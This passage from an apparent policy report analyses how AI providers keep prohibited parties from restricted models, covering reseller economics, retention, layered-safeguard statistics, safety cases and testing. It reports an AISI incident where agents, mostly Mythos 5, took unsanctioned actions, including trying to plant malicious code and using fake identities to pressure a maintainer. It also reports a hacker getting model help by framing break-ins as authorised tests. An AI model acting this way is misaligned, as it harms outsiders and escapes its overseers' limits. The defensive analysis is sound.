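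A provider can easily mislead itself by reporting how long a typical resold account lasts, because the reseller's profit depends on the average. Suppose the provider closes 60% of resold accounts after one day and the other 40% after 30 days. Most accounts last only a day, but the average lifetime is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 30 = 12.6 days, so an average account earns the reseller $63. That leaves a profit of $43 if the account costs $20, and $3 if it costs $60. The provider should therefore work on closing the slow 40% sooner, not on closing the others even faster.

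Resellers can also raise their prices. If a $60 account brings in $10 a day instead of $5, the reseller recovers its cost in six days. But higher prices drive away some customers, which reduces the number of prohibited parties with access even if the reseller stays in business.

Honest customers also bear the higher set-up cost unless the provider designs it carefully. The provider could take a $40 deposit and return it after 30 days of normal use, so a reseller would lose the deposit each time an account closed earlier. A deposit would still be a problem for students and people in poorer countries, so the provider might ask for it only from accounts that show warning signs.

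Anthropic's October measures affect both sides of this calculation. It banned tens of thousands of accounts, some in less than two hours. At $5 a day, an account that lasts two hours earns about 42 cents. Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for some blocked requests, so failed attempts can now cost distillers money. These charges apply in areas where fewer than 0.1% of harmless requests are blocked by mistake. Anthropic says it has turned down significant revenue from distillers.

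A laboratory doesn't need each account to make a profit, because it wants the data. At the invented price of $20 per account, the 24,000 accounts in Anthropic's February disclosure would have cost $480,000, or 3 cents for each of the 16 million exchanges. At $60, they would have cost $1.44 million, or 9 cents per exchange. A well-funded company could afford either, so quick bans put more pressure on resellers than on laboratories. Quick bans still help against a laboratory that buys its access from resellers.

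### Thirty days of records

Many of these signals depend on records that customers with confidential documents would rather the provider didn't keep. A thief could steal the records or a court could demand them, and Anthropic's promise to use its Fable 5 records only for safety doesn't protect customers from either risk.

Anthropic keeps Fable 5 traffic for 30 days because some misuse becomes visible only later. Suppose staff confirm on the 20th day of a campaign that an account is distilling the model. The records let them read everything the account has sent and search other accounts for the same pattern of prompts. Without the records, staff could watch only new traffic, and the operator may have already stopped.

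The normal thirty-day limit on keeping records is short compared with the campaigns. Anthropic's figures for Alibaba cover three months, so by the end about two thirds of the requests would have been older than the limit. A provider that wants evidence of a whole campaign has to save a suspicious account's records before they expire, and it needs a rule about who may decide to save them.

The provider can also keep less than the full text. Request times, token counts and payment details reveal little about a customer's secrets but are enough to show round-the-clock use and many of the links between accounts. The provider could store a fingerprint of each prompt, a short code that is similar for similar texts. It could then find thousands of variations of one prompt without keeping any of them. But a fingerprint isn't completely private, because someone who already has a document can check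 whether the customer sent it.

Another option is to keep only the requests that software has flagged. If it flags 1%, the provider can delete the other 99% immediately, but if staff discover a new kind of misuse a week later, they can't search the deleted requests for it. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards have the same weakness. The compromise is probably acceptable for a bank whose staff the provider knows well, but it is harder to defend for an account that someone opened yesterday with a prepaid card.

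Retention can also affect people who never chose the provider. According to Infobae, Moonshot secretly passed some of its customers' requests to Anthropic's Claude and presented the answers as coming from its Kimi models. CNN Chile reports that one request came from a user who, according to Anthropic, was apparently affiliated with China's People's Liberation Army and wanted to analyse video surveillance of a specific person. Anthropic could identify that request because it had access to the content, and it had the same access to every other request Moonshot passed on, including harmless ones.

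### When a cloud company serves the model

When a cloud company sells a developer's model, the cloud company holds the account and payment records. The developer sees the requests only if its contract with the cloud company provides for that.

Who monitors use depends on the contract and sometimes on the model. Anthropic's 30-day storage rule for Fable 5 also applies on other companies' platforms, but it doesn't specify who reads the stored text. Amazon Bedrock, for example, still lacked the human review that Anthropic's cyber programme normally requires.

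A campaign spread across several companies looks smaller than it is, because each company sees only its own share of the accounts. Anthropic found that proxy networks spread their traffic over its own API and third-party clouds. Suppose a network has 900 accounts, 300 on the developer's API and 300 on each of two clouds, and each company investigates any group of more than 500 linked accounts. None of the three will investigate. If they compare payment details and timing, they'll find one group of 900.

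Each company can send the others a list of suspicious addresses and the times they were active, to check against their own records, without sharing customers' text. A match should lead to a review rather than an automatic ban, because an address that belongs to a relay this week may belong to an honest customer next week. Any contractual deadline for acting on the developer's warnings has to be short. In the invented resale business, where accounts cost $20, the reseller would still make a profit if the cloud company took five days to close an account, even if the developer had found it within an hour.

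## Building the argument that prohibited parties are kept out

Every check described so far stops some prohibited parties and misses others. To find out whether the checks together are good enough, a provider has to write down its argument that they are and look for weak points. Engineers in other dangerous industries call such a document a safety case. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, follows a British defence standard in defining a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment.

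A developer can argue that its model isn't capable of the harm in question (an "inability" argument), or that it is capable but controls keep the risk low. Tarn, the invented provider with four access paths, can't make an inability argument because its restricted model is good at finding flaws in software, so it has to show that its controls work.

### The claim and the adversaries

Tarn's managers choose to claim that, over the next twelve months, the chance that any prohibited party gets answers from the restricted model, on any path, is below 10%. They avoid the broader claim that prohibited parties can't use the model, because no evidence could establish it and one counterexample would refute it. Under the narrower claim, one answer counts the same as a million. That suits a model that could enable damage by producing a single working exploit, but a limit on volume would make more sense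 for distillation.

The claim also has to specify who is trying to get access. Tarn describes each adversary by their resources and how long they will keep trying, because a check that stops someone who tries for an afternoon may not stop someone who keeps trying for a year.

| Adversary | Means | Patience |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider with a friend at the contractor | A borrowed login and no budget | Days |
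| A reseller | Pooled accounts, rented identities, some thousands of dollars | As long as the business pays |
| A competing laboratory | Engineers and millions of dollars | Months, over several model releases |
| A foreign intelligence service | Staff who break into networks or recruit employees | Years |

Ansari rated few existing controls as adequate against a state, and Tarn has no evidence that its own controls are better. Tarn therefore limits the claim to outsiders, resellers and laboratories, and states that the 10% figure doesn't cover intelligence services.

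Limits on scope can also hide a problem. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on layered safeguards for generative AI, excludes weight theft and the manipulation of authorised people from its formal results. Those exclusions are reasonable for a proof about filters, but an access analysis with the same exclusions would leave out the risk that an outsider persuades a tester to share a login, which may be Tarn's biggest problem.

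Tarn then lists its assumptions: its inventory of paths is complete, the cloud company reports honestly, nobody steals the weights, and conditions stay roughly the same all year. For each assumption, Tarn names a person who would notice if it stopped being true. For example, the purchasing manager would hear if the contractor hired a subcontractor.

### Naming the threats

A shared catalogue helps analysts avoid overlooking threats. MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the government, publishes *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The July 2026 release groups attack techniques under 16 tactics, which are an attacker's immediate goals, such as "Credential Access" or "Exfiltration". Each technique has a number, so two companies can compare incidents without first agreeing on vocabulary.

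Four techniques cover most of what this kind of analysis needs:

- MITRE's *Valid Accounts* (AML.T0012) is the abuse of existing credentials, including API keys.
- MITRE's *AI Model Inference API Access* (AML.T0040) is use of the model through its legitimate interface.
- MITRE's *AI Service Proxies* (AML.T0008.005) covers the relays through which businesses resell access.
- MITRE's *Exfiltration via AI Inference API* (AML.T0024) includes extracting the model itself through its answers.

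Real cases often combine several of these. For example, thieves steal a customer's key (T0012), a reseller sells access to it (T0008.005), and a laboratory uses that access for distillation (T0024). A check could interrupt this sequence at any of the three steps.

ATLAS also labels each technique "Feasible", "Demonstrated" or "Realized". According to MITRE (2026), a new filter based on these labels helps defenders tell emerging threats from mature ones. Valid Accounts is "Realized", so Tarn can't dismiss it as theoretical, but the label doesn't indicate how likely it is to happen at Tarn. MITRE now updates the catalogue monthly, so Tarn should record which release it used.

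ATLAS describes what attackers do, so it is little help with a provider's own lapses or with ordinary business events. For example, an engineer may forget a test endpoint, or an approved customer may get a new owner based in an unsupported region. Tarn has to find those cases through its path inventory and its ownership checks.

### Evidence and estimates for four paths

For each path, Tarn records the main threat, the layers of defence and the evidence that they work. It then estimates the chance that a prohibited party will get through during the year.

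| Path | Main threat | Layers | Evidence | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public API | Someone uses an approved customer's stolen key (Valid Accounts) | Identity check, credential check, monitoring | Test results and two years of logs | 2% |
| Cloud platform | An approved customer resells access (AI Service Proxies) | The cloud company's checks, Tarn's scanning software | An audit report and records of past alerts | 3% |
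| Contractor environment | A tester passes on the shared key (Valid Accounts) | The contractor's checks on its staff | A signed contract | 10% |
| Internal test endpoint | An intruder on the office network finds it (the "Lateral Movement" tactic) | The office network's own protection | None | 5% |

If breaches of the four paths are independent, the chance that none occurs is 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.90 × 0.95, or 81.3%. The chance of at least one breach is therefore 18.7%, and Tarn's claim fails.

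| Change | Chance of at least one breach in a year |
|---|---|
| None | 18.7% |
| Remove the public API's risk entirely | 17.1% |
| Close the test endpoint | 14.4% |
| Halve the contractor's risk | 14.2% |
| Close the test endpoint and halve the contractor's risk | 9.7% |

Securing the public API perfectly would reduce Tarn's total risk by only 1.6 percentage points, although the security team probably spends most of its time on the API, which carries most of the traffic. Closing the test endpoint could take an afternoon and would reduce the total by more than twice as much. If giving the contractor's testers separate credentials halves the risk at the contractor, the two changes together would bring Tarn just under its 10% limit.

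The margin is too small to rely on. If the contractor's risk after the repair is 8% rather than 5%, the total is 12.5% and the claim fails again. The contractor estimate matters most but has some of the weakest evidence, since a signed contract shows what the firm promised, not what its testers do.

Two years of logs without a breach are also weak evidence that the risk is low. If the API's true risk of a breach were 20% a year, Tarn would still have a 64% chance (0.8 × 0.8) of seeing none in two years. An estimate as low as 2% has to rest mainly on tests and on incidents at similar companies.

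A laboratory that fails this year can try again with the next model, so its chance of succeeding at least once grows over time. If the yearly chance stays the same, 18.7% becomes 46% over three years, and 9.7% becomes 26%.

The assumption that the paths are independent matters little here, because the total lies between 10% and 20% however the paths are related. It would be 10% if every breach of another path happened in a year when the contractor's path was also breached, and 20% if no two breaches fell in the same year. The assumption is much riskier when Tarn applies it to the layers on a single path.

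### When layers fail together

Developers often defend layered safeguards by comparing them to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, where each slice covers the holes in the one before it. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) uses this comparison in its update on technical safeguards. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), which covers AI safety methods in general, compares one safeguard that fails 1% of the time with a set of safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If ten of the weaker safeguards fail independently, all ten fail together only once in ten billion cases. But according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth."

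Tarn's public API has three layers: an identity check, a credential check and monitoring. In tests, each layer stops 90% of attempts. If the layers fail independently, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of attempts get through.

Now suppose that 20% of attackers hold an approved customer's valid credentials. The customer has already passed the identity check and the credentials are genuine, so only monitoring can stop these attackers, and it misses 10% of them. The overall chance that an attacker succeeds is then 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.001, or 2.1%, about twenty times the original 0.1%. With a hundred separate attackers, the chance that at least one succeeds rises from about 10% to 88%.

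Tarn's tests missed this because the testers had no valid credentials. Against the real mix of attackers, the identity and credential checks would each stop only 72%. Multiplying with the corrected failure rates gives 0.28 × 0.28 × 0.1, or 0.8%, which is still far too low an estimate of how many attackers get through, because the two checks fail for the same people.

The calculation also shows where to spend money. If Tarn improved both the identity check and the credential check from 90% to 99%, the total would fall only from 2.1% to 2.0%. Halving the number of attackers with valid credentials, for instance by binding each credential to a machine, would cut the total to 1.1%, and halving what monitoring misses would cut it to 1.0%.

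*SAGE* states that if a single cause defeats every layer for some share of attackers, adding layers can't show that the combined miss rate is below that share. Suppose 1% of Tarn's attackers are approved employees whose misuse looks exactly like their normal work. They would pass all three checks and any fourth that relied on the same information. *SAGE* therefore recommends layers that differ in supplier, training data and the kind of information they use.

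Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how much such differences matter for checks that approve or block AI agents' actions. The study covered 1,119 actions, 560 of which the checks should block. Some checks were AI models acting as judges, and another was a set of fixed rules that searched the text for patterns.

| Pair of checks | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, as measured |
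|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed rules and one AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The rules were less accurate than either judge, but pairing them with a judge worked better than pairing the two judges, because the rules missed different cases. Yang converts the results into a number of independent layers by dividing the logarithm of the joint miss rate by the logarithm of the typical individual miss rate. For the two judges this is ln 0.052 ÷ ln 0.105, or about 1.3, so the second judge added about a third of a layer. The rules and one judge together counted as about two layers.

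A check's accuracy when used alone can therefore be a poor guide to its value alongside other checks. When Yang added rules to the rule set, its misses fell by 20%, but it caught no more of the actions that three judges together had let through. Tarn should assess a new check by what it catches that the others miss.

These results are about agents' actions, and nobody in the study was trying to defeat the checks. Even then, the rules missed 52.9% on one outside collection of cases, so Tarn can't reuse the figures. Yang also found that five conclusions reversed depending on whether requests referred to a human were counted as stopped. For Tarn, a suspicious request hasn't been stopped if it waits in a queue while the account keeps working.

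### From effort to risk

Tarn's claim is about the chance of a breach, but a breach by a bored student does less harm than one by a criminal. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes how a developer could also estimate harm. The paper's hypothetical developer runs an AI assistant that could help people cause a large-scale disaster, and wants to show that the added risk stays below a threshold T.

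The argument breaks that claim into three smaller ones. The first is that the assistant adds significant risk only by helping novices along one route to harm. The second is that the risk from that route stays below T while the safeguards and response policies are in place. The third is that the safeguards will stay in place for as long as the developer offers the assistant.

The middle claim needs the most support. The developer has to show that its tests don't underestimate the risk over the coming month, that the estimated risk is below T, and that it will fix any problem within a month of noticing that the risk is rising.

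The tests measure effort. A red team, meaning people whom the developer pays to get past the safeguards, works through a set of harmful requests. For each member, the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent. It combines these curves with experts' estimates of how many people attempt the harm, how long they persist and how much damage a success causes. The risk in any scenario is

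R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where a is the number of attempts a year, D is the damage from each success, p(t) is the chance that someone who spends time t succeeds, and f(t) describes how long people are willing to spend. The risk that the assistant adds is R with the safeguarded assistant minus R without any assistant. (The printed formula for the second term seems to contain a slip, since it uses the success curve for the unrestricted assistant.)

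Safeguards enter the calculation as lost time. If r requests take time r/Q without safeguards, and getting past the safeguards for those requests takes an extra E(r), then

p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unrestricted(r/Q).

In other words, the attacker reaches the same chance of success, but later, and some attackers give up before then.

In an invented example, ten people a year attempt the harm. Each needs answers to 60 requests and then has a 10% chance of success, and each success causes $100 million of damage.

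| Situation | Days needed | Share who persist that long | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 200 | 2% | 0.02 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 120 | 5% | 0.05 |
| Unrestricted assistant | 30 | 60% | 0.60 |

The safeguarded assistant adds 0.03 successes a year, or $3 million of expected damage. If T is $5 million, the developer can offer it.

Clymer and colleagues evaluate account bans separately, because constant bans would interrupt the red team's search for other weaknesses. The developer tells the red team's members when it would have banned them and adds time to their score. Another red team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, and experts adjust for illegal methods that the testers can't use.

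That adjustment can decide the result for access conditions. Suppose the developer bans an account after every five harmful requests, so an attacker needs 12 accounts and has to replace 11. If each replacement takes four days, bans add 44 of the 90 extra days in the example. If the attacker can rent a verified account in an hour, bans add only 11 hours. The whole attempt then takes about 76 days, and if 15% of people persist that long, the assistant adds 0.13 successes a year, or $13 million. The developer would be well over its threshold even though its filters were no weaker.

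Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the one-month response time is arbitrary, but they show how to test it. In a simulation with example values, all safeguards suddenly stop working, and the risk takes three months to cross the threshold. Responding within a month would be soon enough in that case, because the harm takes a long time to prepare.

Tarn can't assume the same. The method works poorly when a few requests are enough to cause serious harm, and one working exploit may be enough for an attacker who already has a target. It also assumes attackers are novices with less than $30,000, so it doesn't cover the laboratories in Tarn's claim. It fits distillation better in at least one respect, because distillers need many answers.

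Clymer and colleagues call their calculation "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters". Nobody knows, for example, what share of would-be attackers would persist for 120 days. The model can still show which guesses matter. In the example, the price and speed of rented accounts greatly affect the result, and a provider can investigate both.

### What exclusion achieves when other models are available

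The baseline in this calculation deserves as much attention as the safeguards. Suppose anyone can download an open model that lets attackers do the same work in 60 days, and 25% of them persist that long. Expected successes are then 0.25 a year even without the developer's assistant. The safeguarded assistant adds no expected successes, because attackers would choose the open model, which is quicker. The safeguards therefore prevent 0.35 successes a year (0.60 minus 0.25), down from 0.55 without the open model.

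The effect of excluding a prohibited party therefore depends on the best model it can get elsewhere. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The estimate used an index that combines many benchmarks, on which the average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

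The lag between open and closed models may be longer for cyber skills. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The open model GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on short tasks and one from almost seven months earlier in longer simulated attacks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October estimate of 6 to 7 months. The American government's testing centre, CAISI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open model at its release but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

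All these estimates depend on the test set-up. The newsletter Interconnects objects that simple, standardised tests give an incomplete picture, because developers train their models to work inside more elaborate coding tools.

The case for excluding prohibited parties is that a few months of delay are valuable. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare. Defenders can't recover this time once an equally capable open model is released.

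A short lead is also easier to protect than a long one. If Tarn's 18.7% yearly chance of a breach is spread evenly over the year, the chance during a four-month lead is 6.7%, or 3.3% after the two repairs. But breaches probably cluster around a launch, as the Mythos Preview and MiniMax cases suggest, so Tarn's checks have to work from the first day.

Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, calls the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wants governments to prepare for a world in which everyone can run a model as strong as Mythos 5 locally. His main example is a modestly skilled hacker who broke into at least 14 companies with help from Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Uren argues that the hacker could now automate just as much of the work with an open model on his own computer.

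Price supports his view. AISI spent about $85 on a long simulated attack with either of two Claude Opus models. It estimated the cost at $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model got less far. Open models can also already exploit slow updates. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM 5.3 had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working exploits, at about $1,000 each, before users received the updates. A head start for defenders is worth less if fixing a flaw also alerts attackers to it.

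But Uren's example is weak evidence about access conditions, because anyone could sign up for the two models the hacker used. The models rarely objected to his requests because he presented the break-ins as authorised tests. Uren concludes that recognising such misuse takes more context about the user, which is a reason to check who the user is. He also accepts that the open model Kimi 2.5 was worse than the leading closed models at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, which is the kind of ability that providers restrict.

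The disagreement arises partly because people are considering different capabilities. Open models are already adequate for ordinary hacking, so excluding someone from a better model changes little. But the best closed models may still be able to find serious new flaws in well-tested software that no downloadable model can find. AISI cautions that its results don't show whether open models will match the large improvements it saw in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

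The lag also depends on how well exclusion works. Anthropic accuses several of the laboratories that publish open models of distilling Claude. If distillation contributes as much to their progress as Anthropic says, the four-month lag partly reflects past failures to keep them out, and better access conditions would lengthen it. If distillation contributes little, these laboratories would catch up nearly as fast even if they were kept out.

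A provider shouldn't use the existence of other models as a general excuse for removing restrictions. If Tarn removes its restrictions because a competitor's closed model is easy to get, and the competitor then does the same because of Tarn, both have weakened their conditions without either model becoming safer. An open model is a better reason to remove restrictions, since no provider can withdraw it.

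Tarn can build this into its claim by testing each leading open model on the same tasks as its restricted one. While its own model is clearly ahead, it keeps the full vetting and concentrates its monitoring on the first months after release. Once an open model does equally well, Tarn can admit more defenders with lighter checks, though it still has to refuse customers under sanctions.

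## Testing the conditions and judging the analysis

Tarn based its estimate for the contractor on a signed contract and had no evidence for its estimate for the test endpoint. A provider can replace guesses like these with measurements by trying to get past its own access conditions, with permission and within limits.

### Five kinds of test

A configuration review compares the current settings with the ones the provider intended. Tarn's engineers would list every account, role and machine that can call the restricted model, then cross out those with a recorded approval. Any entry left is either a mistake or an approval that nobody wrote down.

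AI models can do part of this work. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, from July 2026, describes how the British institute used models to search its own research platform for misconfigurations over two weeks. AISI ran the search on a separate copy of the platform with no real users or data, and assumed that the attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access. The models found a five-step route by which such a user could reach other people's work. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found the route for less than £150 in usage charges.

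Having a model read the source code was the easiest method to set up, but it took the most staff time because experienced engineers had to sort real flaws from exaggerated ones. Agents that probed the running system produced firmer findings. A staging copy contains only what engineers knew to copy, so tests on it would miss a forgotten endpoint like Tarn's.

In a sign-up test, people who actually have the excluded trait apply for accounts. A volunteer who lives in Moscow and uses a real passport and bank card tests the whole check, while a Londoner who types in a Moscow address tests only whether the form rejects Moscow addresses. Eligible people should apply at the same time, because otherwise a check that refused everybody would get a perfect score. The staff who decide on applications shouldn't know which ones are tests.

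A credential-leak drill uses a decoy key that gives no access to any model. The coordinator leaves the key where real ones often end up, such as a script in the company's shared code, and times how long it takes someone to report and disable it. In a second exercise, a tester uses a valid test credential from a machine outside the allowlist to check that the endpoint rejects the request.

To measure detection time, staff imitate misuse with harmless content. Twenty test accounts might share a payment card and send thousands of variations of one question about cake recipes, which resembles distillation except in subject. Staff then record the time from the first request until the case reaches somebody who can close the accounts. Tests like this can reveal differences between controls that a list of installed controls would not show. When AISI watched its own alarms during the search for misconfigurations,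 a basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agents' activity, while a more advanced one flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to assume credentials.

A revocation drill needs a dummy account on each access path, sending a harmless request every minute. Someone orders the withdrawal through the normal channel, and the last successful response shows when access ended. One dummy account should belong to an agent in the middle of a long task, to test whether the endpoint rechecks permissions after sign-in. At least one drill should begin outside working hours, because the order of 12 June arrived after five on a Friday.

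### Permissions and limits

Each test needs written permission from whoever owns the systems it touches. Tarn can authorise a test of its own endpoints, but not of the cloud company's or the contractor's. The permission should specify the testers, accounts, paths and dates, the maximum number of requests, and who can stop the test. The coordinator keeps a record of everything the testers do, so that staff can later tell the test from a real attack in the same week.

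A sign-up test ends when the account opens, so the account can connect to a stand-in model instead of the restricted one. Testers can't legally use forged papers, and a provider can't legally serve a sanctioned person, even as an experiment. The provider can test its name screening by adding an invented name to a test copy of the sanctions list. To imitate a rented identity, one colleague can pass the check using their own identity and hand the account to another.

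When the limits on a test are too loose, AI agents can act against outsiders, as AISI learned in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cyber challenge for agents that AISI ran 122 times, with open internet access and the developers' cyber filters switched off. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

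AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved. It hadn't told the agents to keep their activity away from the live internet or to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, an error in the instructions also made the task look impossible to complete within its scope.

These runs measured the models' capabilities and didn't test access conditions, but a provider that uses agents for a configuration review faces the same hazard. Written limits may be enough for a human tester, but the network should also enforce an agent's limits. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access instead of granting it by default, and it is adding monitoring that can block actions outside the permitted scope during a test.

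### Measures and how they mislead

The tests, together with ordinary records, supply seven useful measures.

| Measure | What it counts | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful acceptance rate | Share of prohibited applicants who get an account | Testers may be less determined than real applicants |
| Wrongful refusal rate | Share of eligible applicants who don't get one | People who give up halfway never appear as refusals |
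| Cost of a working account | Money and time a prohibited party needs to reach the model | An average hides the cheapest path, which most people will choose |
| Account lifetime | Time from a prohibited account's first request to its closure | Accounts that nobody has found have no closing date |
| Time to detect | Time from the first misuse to a warning that someone can act on | Staff may start the clock at the first sign they noticed |
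| Time to revoke | Time from the decision to the last answer | A drill on one path in office hours says little about other paths at night |
| Share of traffic on monitored paths | Tokens on monitored paths, divided by all tokens | A tiny path may lead to the most dangerous capability |

The first two measures should be reported together, since a provider can improve either one by making the other worse. Both should also be reported with the number of trials. If 2 of 40 prohibited testers get an account, the measured rate is 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 17%.

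The cost of an account depends on who is buying. If Tarn's testers need three days and $200 to open an account lawfully, but a broker sells one for $10, the relevant cost is nearer $10. It is somewhat higher than $10 because some of the accounts that brokers sell won't work. If half fail, a working one costs $20 on average.

Account lifetimes look shorter than they are when the provider counts only the accounts it has closed. Suppose prohibited parties opened 100 accounts 90 days ago. The provider closed 60 of them after two days each and has never noticed the other 40. Its records show an average lifetime of two days, but the true average so far is (60 × 2 + 40 × 90) ÷ 100, or about 37 days. Seeded accounts help because the coordinator knows how many there are, including those the monitoring team missed.

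The time taken to contain an incident can differ greatly depending on whether it is measured from the alarm or from the start of the behaviour. In AISI's incident, the agents' unsanctioned behaviour began on 25 July, an alarm went off on the morning of 28 July, and AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alarm, about three days after the behaviour began. AISI says that monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran could have caught the behaviour sooner.

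Measuring performance also changes how people work. If managers judge a monitoring team by its detection time, the team has a reason to concentrate on easy cases. If every drill uses the same topic, such as cake recipes, the team will soon learn to recognise drills. Somebody outside the team should design the drills and vary them.

### What a clean result proves

If 100 prohibited testers try to open an account and all of them fail, the true success rate may still be above zero. If each attempt had a 3% chance of success, all 100 would still fail about 4.8% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰). Zero successes would therefore be surprising if the true rate were much above 3%, but not if it were 1% or 2%.

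Statisticians express this as a 95% upper bound, the value of p for which n clean trials would have a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n once n is large.

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the chance of success per attempt |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

The bound applies to one attempt, whereas Tarn's claim covers a whole year. If prohibited parties make 50 independent attempts in a year and each has a 3% chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is 78%. To keep that probability below 10%, the chance per attempt would have to be about 0.2%, and Tarn would need about 1,420 clean trials to support that figure. A hundred clean trials are enough to rule out a badly broken check, but far too few to support Tarn's claim.

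Even the 3% bound assumes that the trials were independent and resembled the attempts Tarn worries about. If five testers made 20 attempts each, and the outcome depended entirely on which passport a tester held, Tarn effectively ran only five trials, and the bound rises to 45%. Trials can also influence one another. In AISI's cyber challenge, one agent left accounts and instructions on a public website, and later agents found and used them.

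Attackers who adapt don't fit the calculation, because they learn from each refusal and choose the path they expect to work best. One who succeeds can sell the method, so a success rate near zero in March may be near 100% in April without any change to the check. Better evidence of how well the check stops such people is how much time and money skilled testers needed to get past it when they were free to change their approach. The misuse safety case by Clymer and colleagues starts from this quantity.

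One success in 100 attempts raises the upper bound on the success rate only from 3.0% to 4.7%, but it matters more than that increase suggests because it shows that a way in exists. After repairing the flaw, the provider has to restart the count from zero, because the earlier trials tested a different system.

### AISI's principles for evaluating safeguards

In February 2025 AISI published a five-step method for judging whether safeguards against misuse are good enough, along with a template of questions for developers. AISI's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* is the full paper, and AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* summarises the steps:

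1. State what the safeguards must achieve, against whom, and under what assumptions. A rule that users may not do something becomes a requirement that the safeguards must prevent it.
2. List the planned safeguards.
3. Gather evidence that they work, and have outsiders either collect some of it or assess it.
4. Plan regular reassessments, since new ways around the safeguards will appear.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and write down why. AISI also sees value in showing this justification to outside reviewers and publishing a redacted version.

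For the second step, AISI sorts safeguards into three groups. System safeguards stop people who already have access from getting harmful behaviour out of the model. Access safeguards keep threat actors from reaching the system at all. Maintenance safeguards keep the other two working. An analyst who lists all three is less likely to present good filters as proof that prohibited parties have no access. The principles don't cover theft of the model.

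The method suits access conditions, but AISI's examples of evidence fit filters better. They include red-team attacks, tests on existing datasets, and automated attempts to break the safeguards. Nothing in the summary resembles a sign-up test or a revocation drill, so a provider like Tarn would have to add those under the third step.

The principles did not specify which measurements to use or what threshold each should meet at a given level of risk. In May 2025, AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* addressed this with an example, the misuse safety case by Clymer and colleagues. The developer in that example also keeps measuring the risk after launch, for instance by paying people who report jailbreaks.

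AISI's list of posts up to 26 October 2026 includes no revised edition of the principles. The closest later post, from 12 October, is about technical best practice for frontier developers. According to AISI (2026), an international network of government institutes completed its first best-practice guidance in July, but that guidance is about evaluating AI in general.

### How outsiders graded the companies' frameworks

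Many AI companies publish a safety framework, a policy that explains how they identify and limit catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) graded twelve of these frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

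None of the criteria deals with access control on its own. Stelling and colleagues include it under "deployment measures", together with filters and monitoring. How precisely a company defines these measures counts for 60% of their score, and proof that they are sufficient counts for 40%. The industry's Frontier Model Forum treats access control as a separate category, which it defines as covering who can use a model, which capabilities they can reach, and how the model interacts with outside systems.

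| Company | Measures precisely defined | Proof that they suffice | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | 50% | 25% | 40% |
| G42 | 50% | 0% | 30% |
| Meta, Microsoft, Amazon | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| xAI, NVIDIA | 25% | 10% | 19% |
| Magic, Cohere | 25% | 0% | 15% |
| Naver | 10% | 10% | 10% |

To get full marks on proof, a company must show in advance that its measures will reach a stated target. The study's example is a set of experiments showing that a certain amount of training makes a model resist 99.9% of jailbreaks. For an access condition, the equivalent might be sign-up tests before launch that show a wrongful acceptance rate below 1%. Such proof requires a target, but no company scored above 10% for setting numerical targets for its deployment safeguards.

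Companies did somewhat better on protecting models from theft. Amazon scored 50% for proof in this area because it checks some of its security measures with formal methods, which verify mathematically that a system follows its rules. A provider could try the same methods on the rules that set which accounts may call which models.

The scores measure what companies have written, so a company that promises much and does little scores higher than one with careful checks and a vague policy. A company also gets credit for describing a process, even if the process is poor. The law may encourage vagueness, since California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of the company's own framework, and a vague promise is harder to violate.

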